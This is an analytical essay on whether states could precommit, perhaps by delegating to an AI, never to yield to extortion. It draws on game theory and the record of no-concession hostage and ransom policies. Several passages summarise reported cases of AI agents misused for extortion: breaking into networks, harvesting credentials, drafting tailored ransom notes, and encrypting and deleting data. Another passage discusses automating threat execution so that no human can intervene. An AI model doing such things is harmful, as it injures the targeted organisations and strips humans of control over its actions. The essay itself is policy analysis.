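# Committing a state in advance never to yield to AI-enabled extortion

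## Extortion between states and what AI adds to it

Extortion between states occurs when one government threatens to harm another to get something from it. The threatening government may demand territory, money or a change of policy, and it may threaten military or economic harm or an attack on computer systems. One long-standing idea is for governments that expect such threats to commit publicly to always refusing, so that nobody gains by threatening them. But a government under threat can change its mind, and the threatening side knows this. A state could conceivably avoid this problem by handing the decision to an AI system that will not yield. No state is known to have done so. Analysis of the idea therefore relies on game theory, the record of human no-concession policies and early evidence on how AI models behave.

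### What counts as an extortionate threat

In an extortionate threat, one party (the threatener) declares that it will harm another (the target) unless the target meets a demand, and it would do the harm only to influence the target. For example, a government might threaten to cut its neighbour's undersea cables unless the neighbour hands over an island. This threat is extortionate because cutting the cables would not in itself benefit the government. Yielding means meeting the demand, in whole or in part, and execution means carrying out the harm after a refusal.

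Some ordinary dealings between states resemble extortion. A warning announces a harm that the speaker would do anyway for its own reasons, as when a government tells its neighbour that it will close the border if an epidemic there spreads. In a trade, a refusal leaves the other side with what it already had, so an exporter that keeps its gas when a buyer will not pay takes nothing from the buyer. Punishment for a broken rule responds to something the other party did first, as when the members of a trade treaty raise tariffs on a member that has breached it.

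The line is disputed because it depends on the "default option", a term from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work. The default option is roughly what each party would have done if it had considered only its own interests. The essay's hard case is a law that punishes people who fail to help in an emergency. Such a law technically extorts help from an egoist, but most people accept it because the average member of society gains from it. The definition above depends on the threatener's reason for doing the harm, and it excludes punishment for a breach. That will not settle every dispute between states, since each side tends to claim that the other broke a rule first.

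### Deterrence, compellence and being believed

Strategists sort threats by their purpose. Deterrence aims to prevent an act, as when a state promises to retaliate if anyone invades it. Compellence, a word coined by the economist Thomas Schelling, aims to force an act, such as surrendering an island. A deterrent threat can stand for decades, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can stall for ever. The extortion considered here is compellence. A state that tries to discourage extortion is practising deterrence, because it wants to prevent others from making the threat.

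Either kind works only if it is credible, meaning the other side believes the speaker will go through with it. This is hard to achieve when going through with it would hurt the speaker too. One remedy is precommitment, a step in advance that makes a later change of course impossible or very damaging to the speaker. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when AI systems interact, defines commitment in much the same way and treats credibility as a separate matter. The distinction is useful because a state can bind itself completely and still gain nothing if its rival doubts that it has done so.

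Writers on strategy usually credit the standard illustration to Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist. Two drivers race towards each other, and whoever swerves loses. One pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of the other. That driver can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve or crash, and the driver with fewer options wins. The trick fails if the other driver does not see the wheel go or has just thrown one away too. The fear of being second can push both sides into a commitment race, in which each hurries to bind itself first.

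### State A, State B and the power grid

Suppose State A threatens to disable State B's power grid unless B gives up a disputed asset. The payoffs below compare each outcome with a world in which A makes no threat.

| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| A threatens and B yields | 10 | −10 |
| A threatens, B refuses and A executes | −3 | −40 |

The numbers are invented for illustration. A loses 3 by carrying out the attack because it uses up access to the grid that it worked to obtain and suffers diplomatically. B loses 40 because its hospitals, water pumps and factories lose electricity.

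Once the threat has arrived, and assuming B believes it, B loses 10 by yielding and 40 by refusing, so it yields and A collects 10. According to the essay on extortion, the payoffs at this stage have the same structure as ordinary bargaining, because both sides do better with a payment than with the harm. But unlike a successful trade, which encourages others to trade with B, a successful threat encourages others to threaten it. B's true loss from yielding may therefore be well above the 10 in the table.

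If B refuses, executing the threat would leave A 3 worse off and bring it nothing. If A let the matter drop, both states would be roughly back at 0, apart from A's embarrassment. A therefore has a reason not to execute, and B has a reason to doubt the threat. B has the same problem, because it wants A to believe beforehand that it will refuse, but once it believes the threat it would rather yield.

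*Factors of extortion scenarios* lists some rough conditions under which extortion works well, and A's threat meets them. A can gain 10 and risks losing only 3. Compared with yielding, B would save 10 by refusing if A backed down, but would lose a further 30 if A carried out the threat. Carrying it out would hurt B more than thirteen times as much as it would hurt A.

B could attack these conditions with a counterthreat. The essay gives an example in which Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she demands $1,000. If Bob has a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it in reply, then pressing Alice's button in effect costs her $2,500, five times as much as before, and costs Bob $11,000. But if she presses anyway, Bob ends up worse off than he would have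 without the counterthreat, and he has to make her believe that he would reply at his own expense. A refusal policy, meaning a rule for answering extortionate threats that the target fixes before any threat arrives, instead removes the 10 that A hoped to gain and leaves A's cost of carrying out the threat unchanged.

### What AI changes for the threatener

Hammond and colleagues list extortion as one way AI could worsen conflict. They describe threats against people, for example to reveal private information extracted by AI surveillance, and threats against the AI systems that act for people, for example to hack a system and limit what it can do. They argue that if offensive cyber capabilities grow and defences do not keep pace, this kind of conflict could become cheaper and more widespread, and perhaps harder to detect. Their argument describes possible mechanisms, not a measured trend,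 and covers all kinds of actors. These mechanisms would affect State A by changing the payoffs.

AI's most obvious effect is on the cost of an attack. Attacking a power grid has needed skilled people and long preparation. Where AI systems do part of that work, A spends less before it makes the threat, an expense that the table leaves out, and may lose less than 3 when it executes. It can then tolerate more refusals for every success. There is some evidence that the necessary skill is becoming easier to acquire. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, the company concluded that lone criminals no longer lag behind state-sponsored hackers in skill. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and does not present them as typical. If the conclusion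 holds, more states could also act as A.

Cheap attacks also let one threatener work on many targets at once. The essay on extortion considers a threat against ten people. If they coordinate to punish the threatener, each becomes harder to extort; otherwise, the threatener can extort them one at a time with impunity. The essay suggests ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, as a possible example. Small states without firm allies would be in much the same position as the uncoordinated targets.

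AI can also help fit the demand to the target. In the example, B would rather yield than lose its grid as long as it gives up less than 40. A demanded something worth 10 to B, but could have demanded much more if it had known B's limit. A system that can read stolen budgets and internal correspondence in bulk may help A estimate that limit and recognize when B would refuse a large demand but accept a smaller one.

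Automatic execution can make a threat more credible. In the example, B's best hope was that A would not carry out the attack, because A would lose 3 and gain nothing. That hope is gone if A has handed the attack to a system that disables the grid at the deadline unless it registers B's compliance. Hammond and colleagues warn that coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more frequent if actors can make credible threats that depend on complicated demands. They add that such a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives the threatener a reason to remove the human. The Soviet Union applied similar reasoning to nuclear retaliation during the Cold War. Removing the human also means that nobody can stop the system when it makes a mistake.

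A threatener must also convince the target that yielding will spare it. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a ransomware gang, whose demands work better if it can credibly commit to restoring the data after payment. State A would have to persuade B that it will leave the grid alone once it has the asset and won't return next year with another demand. Commitment devices could help A make this promise credible too.

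### Two documented cases of AI-assisted extortion

The public record so far concerns crimes against organisations. Neither of the following cases is an instance of one state coercing another.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations within about a month. They included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, harvested passwords, helped the criminal move through the networks and sorted the stolen files. The criminal threatened to publish the files rather than locking them.

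The model then analysed each organisation's finances to work out a suitable ransom. It drafted notes that cited the organisation's financial figures and number of employees and made threats based on its industry's regulations. The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin within 48 to 72 hours, though Anthropic mentions that some demands were higher. For some targets, the model also prepared fallback plans, such as selling the data or blackmailing individuals named in it. Anthropic banned the accounts.

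This is good first-hand evidence of low cost, many targets and demands tailored to each target, but not of automatic execution, since a person ran the campaign and gave the agent preferred methods. Anthropic does not report how many organisations paid, so the case shows how many targets one extortionist could reach but not how well the threats worked.

Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, describes a more automated attack. Sysdig, the security firm where Clark directs threat research, assesses it as the first documented ransomware attack run from end to end by a language model. The agent broke into a server through a known flaw and moved on to a separate production database, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. When a login failed, the agent diagnosed the fault and sent a working correction 31 seconds later, which Clark takes as a sign that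 no human was typing.

The claim of full autonomy is too strong. Clark later clarified, in ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, that a human set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chose the victim. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* noted that nobody outside Sysdig had confirmed the account, and that Sysdig sells products that detect such attacks.

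If the account is right, payment could not have recovered the records, because the agent generated the encryption key, displayed it once and never stored or sent it. The agent also deleted whole databases, and Clark found no evidence that the backup described in its code existed. The Bitcoin address in the note matches an example from programmers' documentation, and Clark could not tell whether the attacker controlled it. The target therefore had no reason to pay. The equivalent for State B would be to hand over the asset and lose the grid anyway. Automation had made the harm certain, but the promise of relief was worthless, and a target that suspects this will refuse simply because it has nothing to gain by complying.

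Extortion involving State A would differ greatly from these crimes. A criminal can stay anonymous and take payment in Bitcoin, but a state that wants a disputed asset usually has to identify itself, which exposes it to retaliation. The target government also can't hand over such an asset quietly, as it could money from its budget. The crimes show that the means of extortion are getting cheaper, but they are weak evidence of how often states will use those means against each other.

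### The question for State B

Committing in advance is as useful to the target of a threat as it is to the threatener. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a state that refuses to negotiate with terrorists, which may sacrifice some lives while building a reputation that saves more in the long run. State B could adopt an unconditional refusal policy, under which it never yields. To make State A believe in the policy, B could use delegation, which means giving an AI system the power to decide in place of B's government.

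Can B do better by giving up, in advance, its ability to yield? It could then no longer limit its loss to 10. It would end at about 0 if A held back, and at −40 if A made the threat and carried it out anyway.

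## Why a known refusal removes the reason to threaten

A refusal policy protects State B only by changing what State A expects. Game theorists trace this effect by backward induction, which means they start from the last decision in a sequence, work out what the player would do there, and then step back one decision at a time.

### Working back from the last move

In the example, A first chooses whether to threaten. If A does, B yields or refuses, and after a refusal A either carries out the threat or lets the matter drop. A would rather let it drop, and if B can count on that, A has no reason to threaten. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) described the loss a threatener would suffer by carrying out a threat as a built-in implausibility of threats.

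Suppose A has removed the doubt by making execution automatic. B then makes the last decision and would yield, so A makes the threat and collects 10.

If B cannot yield and A knows it, a threat can only end with A carrying it out, which leaves A at −3. Staying quiet leaves A at 0, so A makes no threat and B keeps 0. B improves its result from −10 to 0 by giving up the option to yield, which it would otherwise have chosen. The argument assumes that A is a responsive threatener, meaning one that threatens only if it expects to gain from the threat given the target's policy.

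A will seldom be certain what B will do. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B yields. Let g be A's gain if B yields and c its cost of execution. On average the threat earns A pg and costs it (1 − p)c, so it pays only if

pg > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c/(g + c).

With g = 10 and c = 3, the threshold is 3/13, or about 23%. If A puts the chance of yielding at 30%, it expects to gain 0.9 and makes the threat. At 20%, it expects to lose 0.4 and does not. B therefore only has to convince A that a refusal is at least 77% likely. B's loss of 40 does not affect the threshold. The harm helps A only by making B more willing to yield, which it cannot do if B is unable to yield.

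However, the 23% threshold applies to a demand worth 10, and A chooses the demand. Suppose A sees a 20% chance that B could still back out of its policy, in which case B would give up anything worth less than 40. A demand for 10 is not worth making. But if A demands something worth 30 to both sides, the threshold falls to 3/33, or about 9%, and A can expect to gain from the threat. If A can increase its demand, B has to be much more convincing than the 23% threshold implies.

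### Best beforehand, worst once the threat arrives

Before any threat, a known policy of refusing gives B a payoff of 0, and a known willingness to yield gives it −10. Once B faces a threat that it believes, yielding becomes the better choice. This is true whenever the chance that A will carry out the threat is above one in four, because refusing then loses B more than 10 on average. Economists call a policy like B's refusal time-inconsistent, because it is the best plan to make in advance but B would rather abandon it when the time comes to carry it out.

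A can do the same sums, so a mere promise never to yield hardly changes its estimate of p.

Schelling's answer was precommitment, which takes away the later choice. In bargaining, he wrote, "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled repeatedly seeing precommitment used during his five years working on foreign-aid and military negotiations.

B can bind itself without making it physically impossible to yield. It only has to make yielding worse than refusing, by adding a penalty of more than 30 to the 10 it would already lose by yielding. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a public vow adds some penalty, because a government that breaks it loses credibility. But embarrassment alone is unlikely to amount to a penalty of 30 for a government about to lose its power grid. A penalty that large would also apply if B yielded for a good reason that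 nobody had foreseen.

### Refusing now to discourage later threats

B may also refuse for the sake of its reputation. If A carries out its threat, B loses 40, as much as it would lose by making four concessions at 10 each. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if it prevents more than four concessions, counting the one A is demanding now.

That sum treats future losses as equal to present ones. Suppose threats come once a year and B gives each year's losses 80% of the weight of the previous year's. Refusing now must then prevent seven later concessions instead of four. If the weight is 75% or less, no number of prevented concessions is enough. A government that expects to lose office soon may well discount the future that heavily. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) found the same pattern in a model of competing firms, where a reputation is worth more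 to a firm that will have more occasions to use it and cares more about the future.

It is less obvious why anyone should expect B to refuse tomorrow because it refused today. The economist Reinhard Selten posed this problem as a puzzle about a chain store that operates in a series of markets. In each market, a rival decides whether to enter. If it does, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts both of them. In the last market, the store has no later rivals to scare off, so it shares, and the rival, knowing this, enters. Because that outcome is fixed whatever happens earlier, fighting in the second-last market achieves nothing either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier market, so the store never fights. This is puzzling because fighting the first few rivals seems an obvious way to scare off the rest.

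B is in the same position if it faces a known number of threats, because it would yield to the last threatener and therefore to all of them. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) found the conflict between this logic and plausible behaviour disturbing, and thought that explaining how people really act required a theory of limited rationality. Milgrom and Roberts point out that under this logic, oddly, even a rival that had watched the store fight every previous entrant would confidently expect it not to fight.

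Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that the puzzle disappears if rivals think there is a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it gains from fighting. A weak store then has a reason to imitate a strong one, because a single peaceful response would reveal its weakness and invite every later rival to enter. In one of their examples, rivals start with a one-in-ten suspicion that the store is strong, and they enter only if they think a fight is less than 50% likely. Because they expect the store to fight, all of them stay out until only three markets remain, and the store rarely has to fight.

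Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result with a different kind of doubt. In their model, rivals suspect that the store may be following a fixed rule, such as always fighting, whatever its interests. Fighting still has some deterrent effect even as that suspicion shrinks towards zero. B might likewise gain if threateners suspect that it really cannot yield.

These models are more encouraging for a chain store than for B. Kreps and Wilson assume that the store gains more from keeping out one rival than it loses in a fight. Refusing leaves B 30 worse off than yielding, and each prevented threat leaves it only 10 better off, so B must expect a longer run of threats for refusal to be worthwhile. Kreps and Wilson also admit that small changes in what rivals are unsure about greatly alter the outcome, and that game theory provides no basis for choosing which doubt to assume. Their result shows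 that a reputation for refusing can deter rational opponents, but it cannot be used to predict whether a particular state will acquire one.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Some decision theorists argue that an agent that reasons correctly will refuse threats even if it has not bound itself to do so and has no reputation to protect. They reject causal decision theory, the standard view that an agent should compare acts by what each would cause. Refusing cannot undo a threat that has already been made, so a causal reasoner yields if yielding would do it less harm than refusing.

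Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should ask what would follow if its whole decision procedure gave a different answer. Others may have predicted that answer and acted on the prediction, so the answer can affect which situations the agent faces.

"Functional Decision Theory" illustrates this effect with a blackmailer who holds information that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts her victims perfectly and runs the program only on those who will pay. She therefore blackmails an agent that follows causal decision theory, which would pay once threatened, but not one that follows functional decision theory, which would refuse even then.

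The argument survives some error by the blackmailer. If she has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay, a refuser loses $900 on average and a payer always loses $1,000. The break-even error rate is 0.1%, and above it the agent pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which the agent pays, but by its own arithmetic this must be a slip.)

An earlier paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) by Soares and Fallenstein, describes the approach as choosing a policy, a complete plan of what to do after each possible observation. The agent finds that the best policy includes refusing the threat, so it refuses. Soares and Fallenstein call this reasoning "updateless" because the agent settles on its policy before taking its observations into account.

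The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed *Functional Decision Theory* for a journal, thinks this advice is insane. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not infallibly, and the victim knows that nothing similar will ever happen again. Schwarz says the victim should obviously pay. He considers it irrelevant that a person who refuses would probably have escaped blackmail, because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" any more.

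Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He also points out that whether refusers do better depends on how one measures it. Payers do far better among people who have already received a blackmail letter, but refusers may do better over a lifetime because blackmailers leave known refusers alone. The theory also has a technical gap, because nobody knows a general way to work out what would be true if a decision procedure gave a different answer from the one it actually gives. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in their theory.

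Much of this dispute does not affect B's choice, because B is choosing before any threat has arrived. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent at that stage would have reason to count the threats that the agent's disposition prevents. The disagreement is about whether an official who has already received A's ultimatum has a good reason to refuse. Even if functional decision theory is right, A has no reason to assume that B's officials follow it, so B would still have to show A that they will refuse.

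Schwarz suggests a simpler way to get an agent to refuse, by changing what it cares about. A proud or vengeful person may prefer ruin to giving in, and so refuses by ordinary causal reasoning. B's government would need to value its pride at more than 30, which is also how large a penalty would have to be to bind it.

### When refusal fails to deter

The deterrence argument makes four assumptions, each of which can fail: A knows B's policy, believes B will follow it, loses something by carrying out the threat, and gains nothing else from doing so.

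If B keeps its policy secret, A's estimate of p doesn't change, so A makes the threat and B loses 40 instead of 10. The same happens if A learns of the policy only after irrevocably ordering the attack. Some threateners are also unresponsive, meaning that they make threats and carry them out whatever the target's policy is.

Making a threatener believe that a state will refuse is harder than making the threatener aware of the policy. Kreps and Wilson observe that the appearance of being ready to fight may be what deters, whether or not the firm would really gain from fighting. B could therefore try to pretend, but *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that every target wants to look unyielding regardless of its real policy, so a sensible threatener should pay attention only to signals strong enough to be informative. A speech is no evidence of B's policy if a government that secretly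 meant to yield would make the same one.

The last two assumptions concern A's payoff after a refusal. The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | A's payoff if B refuses | Chance of yielding above which the threat pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 23% |
| The attack costs A only 0.5 | −0.5 | 5% |
| A is bluffing and would lose 1 in embarrassment | −1 | 9% |
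| A enjoys B's losses, at a twentieth of their size | −1 | 9% |
| Execution earns A 5 in reputation with other targets | 2 | None: it always pays |

The same logic holds when carrying out an attack lowers A's payoff by less, but B must then make A more certain that B will refuse. If the reduction is 0.5, A is deterred only when it is about 95% sure of a refusal. If there were no reduction, any chance of a concession would make a threat worthwhile.

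The reputational gain is more serious, because it turns A's loss from carrying out the threat into a gain. Suppose A is also threatening five other states, and each becomes 10 percentage points more likely to hand over something worth 10 after seeing B's grid go dark. That is worth 5 to A, so carrying out the threat now nets A 2. This is better than staying quiet, so B's refusal no longer deters A from threatening, even if A is certain that B will refuse. A would still not attack B unprovoked, since the reputation comes from carrying out a threat after a refusal.

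It is unclear how common such gains are. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that executing a threat can make a threatener feared and its later threats more credible, as with the mafia, but can also discourage others from cooperating with it. The essay tentatively concludes that these effects hurt the threatener in most cases. In Kreps and Wilson's work, the danger is greatest when both sides have a reputation to protect. Each then keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first, even though both expect short-run losses. A rival that plays only once has little reason to fight so hard. By the same reasoning, B's refusal should work better against a state with one grievance than against one that extorts habitually.

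A state that always refuses may still face bluffs, because a bluffer risks only embarrassment and even a small chance of success can tempt it. But the state loses nothing to them, whereas one that yields to believable threats loses 10 each time it is fooled.

Up to a point, spite has the same effect as reducing what A loses by carrying out its threat. But if A values B's losses at more than 7.5% of their size, destroying the grid is worth more to A than the 3 it loses by attacking, so A would rather attack than do nothing. A's threat is then no longer extortionate as defined here, because A would do the harm anyway. Refusing has no deterrent value in that case, and B would be better off if it could pay A 10 not to attack.

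A may also misjudge B. Suppose a yielding B would face a threat every time and lose 10 each time, while a refusing B faces one only when A misjudges it, and then loses 40. Refusal is then better as long as A makes this mistake less than a quarter of the time. The threshold in the blackmail story was much lower, at 0.1%, because the harm there was a thousand times the payment and here it is only four times. If A carries out every threat that B refuses, the policy has to prevent more than three quarters of the threats that a yielding B would have faced, whether the rest arrive through misjudgement or for any other reason.

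### Protection and diversion

One state's refusal can also protect other states. Suppose A is considering ten similar states and cannot tell which of them would yield. If seven always refuse, A puts the chance of yielding at 30% and starts making threats. If an eighth joins them, the chance drops to 20%, below the threshold for making threats, and A leaves all ten alone. The two states that would have yielded are protected as well, which gives each state a reason to leave the refusing to others. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes measures against extortion as a public good because states benefit whether or not they contribute. Widespread refusal also reduces how much A's reputation can gain from carrying out a threat, because few of the remaining targets could be frightened into yielding.

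If A can tell the states apart, a firm and well-known policy may only divert the threat to another state. According to the essay, extortionists are likely to pick whichever target they judge most vulnerable. If A can manage just one operation at a time, it may respond to B's policy by threatening B's neighbour, State C, instead, and the total number of threats stays the same. If A can easily threaten every state at once, it has less need to choose and would probably have threatened C anyway. Records of kidnapping and ransomware give some idea of how often such diversion happens.

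When states share a vulnerability, one state's refusal to yield also affects the others. Suppose B and C draw power from the same grid, and A would disable it unless both paid. If A knows that B never yields, it has no reason to threaten the grid, and C is safe too. If A wrongly expects B to yield and makes the threat, C may pay and still lose its electricity because B refused.

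## What no-concession policies have achieved

Some governments refuse as a matter of policy to pay kidnappers, and a few have extended the rule to ransomware gangs. Their experience is the closest thing to a test of whether refusing to pay deters extortion. The results are hard to interpret because governments often adopted these policies during a crisis and applied them unevenly, and people who paid had good reason to hide it.

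### Why hostage-takers may doubt a pledge

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit itself in advance to never negotiating with terrorists. They showed that such a pledge works only if the terrorists believe it. *Terrorism and game theory* (2003) explains their result and attributes the problem to the government not knowing, when it makes the pledge, how damaging a refusal will be. That depends on whom the terrorists seize. If the hostage is important enough, refusing is worse for the government than giving in, and it regrets the pledge.

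The State B example fixed the harm at 40, but a real threatener can look for a worse one. If A could threaten a loss of 60, the penalty needed to bind B would rise from just over 30 to just over 50. Terrorists likewise have a reason to take the hostages a government can least bear to lose.

A no-concession pledge may not stop terrorists even if they believe it. According to *Terrorism and game theory*, a fanatical group may go ahead because a failed operation still advertises its cause or makes martyrs of its members, so the group loses little or nothing if its demands are refused.

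### The American refusal to pay ransom

The U.S. no-concessions policy grew out of a single crisis. In March 1973 the terrorist group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told reporters that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The gunmen heard the news and, hours later, killed two Americans and a Belgian. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, recounts how Nixon's answer to one question became general policy. Jenkins, who began studying hostage-taking for RAND in the early 1970s, writes that American officials mainly wanted host countries to take responsibility for protecting the diplomats on their soil, and that deterrence was not the original aim.

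The United States announced its no-concession policy openly, but kidnappers could easily misread it. The government would not pay ransoms, but it let families and companies pay them. It did not stop other governments from making concessions to free Americans, and it exchanged prisoners with insurgents it did not class as terrorists. In the 1980s the Reagan administration also broke the policy by secretly selling arms to Iran in the hope that Iran would get American hostages in Lebanon released. Some hostages came home, but the kidnappers took others.

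Jenkins argues that kidnappers may not know about a no-concession policy, may not believe it or may not care, and he thinks indifference matters most. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of them. Most of these perpetrators appear to have been criminals after cash, who do not care whether it comes from a government or a family. Other kidnappers wanted publicity, a shield against air strikes or a concession from a different government, and an American refusal would not have denied them any of these.

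The yearly numbers of kidnappings are too small and erratic to show whether the no-concession policy worked. The database records 78 kidnappings of Americans in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with 1993 missing), 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. Americans remained the most frequent victims throughout. But a policy can deter kidnappings even if their number doesn't fall, because it might otherwise have risen.

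### Whether concessions lead to more kidnappings

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tried to estimate what would otherwise have happened. They modelled kidnappings statistically as random events with an underlying rate and looked for dates when that rate changed. They also examined how terrorists' success in winning concessions affected later kidnappings in three groups of countries. Jenkins reports how often kidnappers of each group's citizens obtained a concession.

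| Hostages' nationality | Concessions, 1978–2000 | Concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries with a reputation for conceding | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues estimated that kidnappers' success in winning concessions encouraged between 64% and 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and between 26% and 57% more over 1978–2013. *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), a university press release, quotes Sandler as saying that a government that gives in is "essentially trading one for one". Sandler did not claim that refusal keeps anyone safe. The United States had 84 victims after 2001, more than any other country, but he expected that it would have had even more if it had paid.

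The table shows that the study compared governments whose citizens' kidnappers succeeded at different rates. Even when the hostages came from conceding countries, kidnappers got something in fewer than a quarter of cases. When the hostages were American, they got something in about a tenth, and some of those cases may involve concessions by other governments. The results therefore cannot show what would happen if a government never yielded.

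New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by contrast, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens became hostages. The think tank's data cover 1,185 Westerners taken hostage by terrorist, militant and pirate groups between 2001 and 2016. The largest numbers came from the United States (225), Italy (148), France (143) and Britain (137). France has paid ransoms and Britain has a strict policy against concessions, yet almost the same number of their citizens were taken hostage. These counts are not adjusted for how many people from each country live or travel in dangerous places.

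Part of the disagreement may come from how kidnappers choose their victims. In a war zone they often seize any foreigner they can and learn the nationality later. A French ransom may then encourage them to kidnap foreigners in general, an effect that comparing nationalities would miss. In a 2015 study for West Point, which Jenkins reviews, Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton found little sign that jihadist groups targeted particular nationalities, but they accepted that ransoms might encourage such groups to expand. Americans would then bear some of the consequences of other countries' payments, just as a state that refuses to yield does when State A cannot tell it apart from states that yield.

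Geography could also make no-concession policies appear to deter kidnapping. Jenkins notes that several al-Qaeda kidnappers after 2001 operated in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. Their victims would have come disproportionately from countries that pay, even if the kidnappers had never considered any government's policy.

### What refusal cost the hostages

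A country's policy seems to have had more influence on what happened to hostages after capture. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, compared with 33% of British hostages and 25% of Americans. Loertscher and Milton found that such groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages.

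By a rough calculation from these figures, if policy explained the whole difference in killings, refusing would have to prevent about three quarters of kidnappings to keep the number of murdered hostages the same. That is close to the proportion of threats that State B's policy would have to prevent. Brandt and colleagues' highest estimate is 87% more kidnappings where terrorists win concessions, which would mean that refusing prevents a little under half.

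The comparison probably makes refusal look worse than it is. Jenkins thinks the jihadists' hostility towards the United States was a major reason for the killings, regardless of US ransom policy. Besides saving hostages, the policy also aims to prevent ransoms from buying weapons and released prisoners from returning to violence. But judged only by the number of hostages murdered, refusing may not be justified even if it deters many kidnappings.

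New America also links a tougher French policy to more deaths. Twelve of the 16 French hostage deaths in its records came after a failed rescue attempt in 2010, after which France resolved to pay less often. This is weak evidence about the effect of refusing ransom, because France also resolved to attempt more rescues, which sometimes killed hostages or provoked reprisals. France also still paid some ransoms, including to ISIS in 2014.

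### Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina

Around 1970, three South American governments responded differently to kidnappings by urban guerrillas. Jenkins and his colleagues at RAND studied these cases at the time.

Brazil yielded to guerrillas who kidnapped ambassadors, and it released more prisoners each time. It freed 15 for the American ambassador in September 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom guerrillas seized that December. The guerrillas won every negotiation, but the government made mass arrests in response to each release, and the guerrillas eventually lost the wider conflict.

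Kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused to make concessions. When it would not release 150 prisoners in 1970, guerrillas killed Dan Mitrione, an American public-safety adviser. They seized the British ambassador a few months later. Many of their kidnappings were for publicity and came with no demand for the government to refuse.

Argentina's government also refused to make concessions, but companies there paid. The guerrillas switched from kidnapping officials to kidnapping executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A single kidnapping could bring in more than $1 million, which took Uruguay's guerrillas about 30 bank robberies to raise. This is the clearest example of diversion in the kidnapping record. The government's refusal may have protected its officials by shifting the danger to people whose employers would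 pay.

Kidnapping had declined in all three countries by the mid-1970s. Jenkins attributes this mainly to the suppression of the guerrilla groups, often by brutal means, and argues that what happened to the kidnappers mattered more than any policy on concessions. Families in the United States routinely paid ransoms to ordinary criminals, but kidnapping remained rare because the police usually caught the kidnappers.

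### Italy's attempt to stop families paying

Italy's Law no. 82 of March 1991 provided for freezing the assets of a kidnap victim and the victim's close family, to stop the family from paying a ransom. According to *The ransom option* in The Irish Times, the state argued that it had to sacrifice the individual for the greater good of society.

Kidnapping almost disappeared, but most of the decline came before the law. In *Kidnappings by the 'Ndrangheta*, a study focused on the Calabrian mafia, Barbieri and Mete (2021) counted 688 kidnappings for ransom in Italy between 1968 and 2012. The average fell from 46 a year between 1974 and 1984 to about ten a year between 1985 and 1994. They call the law a "weak explanatory factor".

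They give more weight to politics and policing. Television coverage turned victims' families into national figures and embarrassed a weak government, which responded with tougher prison rules and armed operations. At Luino, the authorities killed an entire gang before it could carry out a kidnapping. The drugs trade also offered the mafia a safer income. A 1998 parliamentary report, excerpted by Mazzenzana (2017) in *Relazione sui sequestri di persona a scopo di estorsione*, credits the capture and conviction of the main organisers with ending kidnapping by one network of gangs in northern Italy.

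The law did not reliably stop payments. Sardinian kidnappers held the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini for 237 days and cut off part of both his ears. They collected five billion lire, half their demand, according to The Independent's *Hostage freed*. Public anger over this and another case led a senator to propose making ransom payments legal again.

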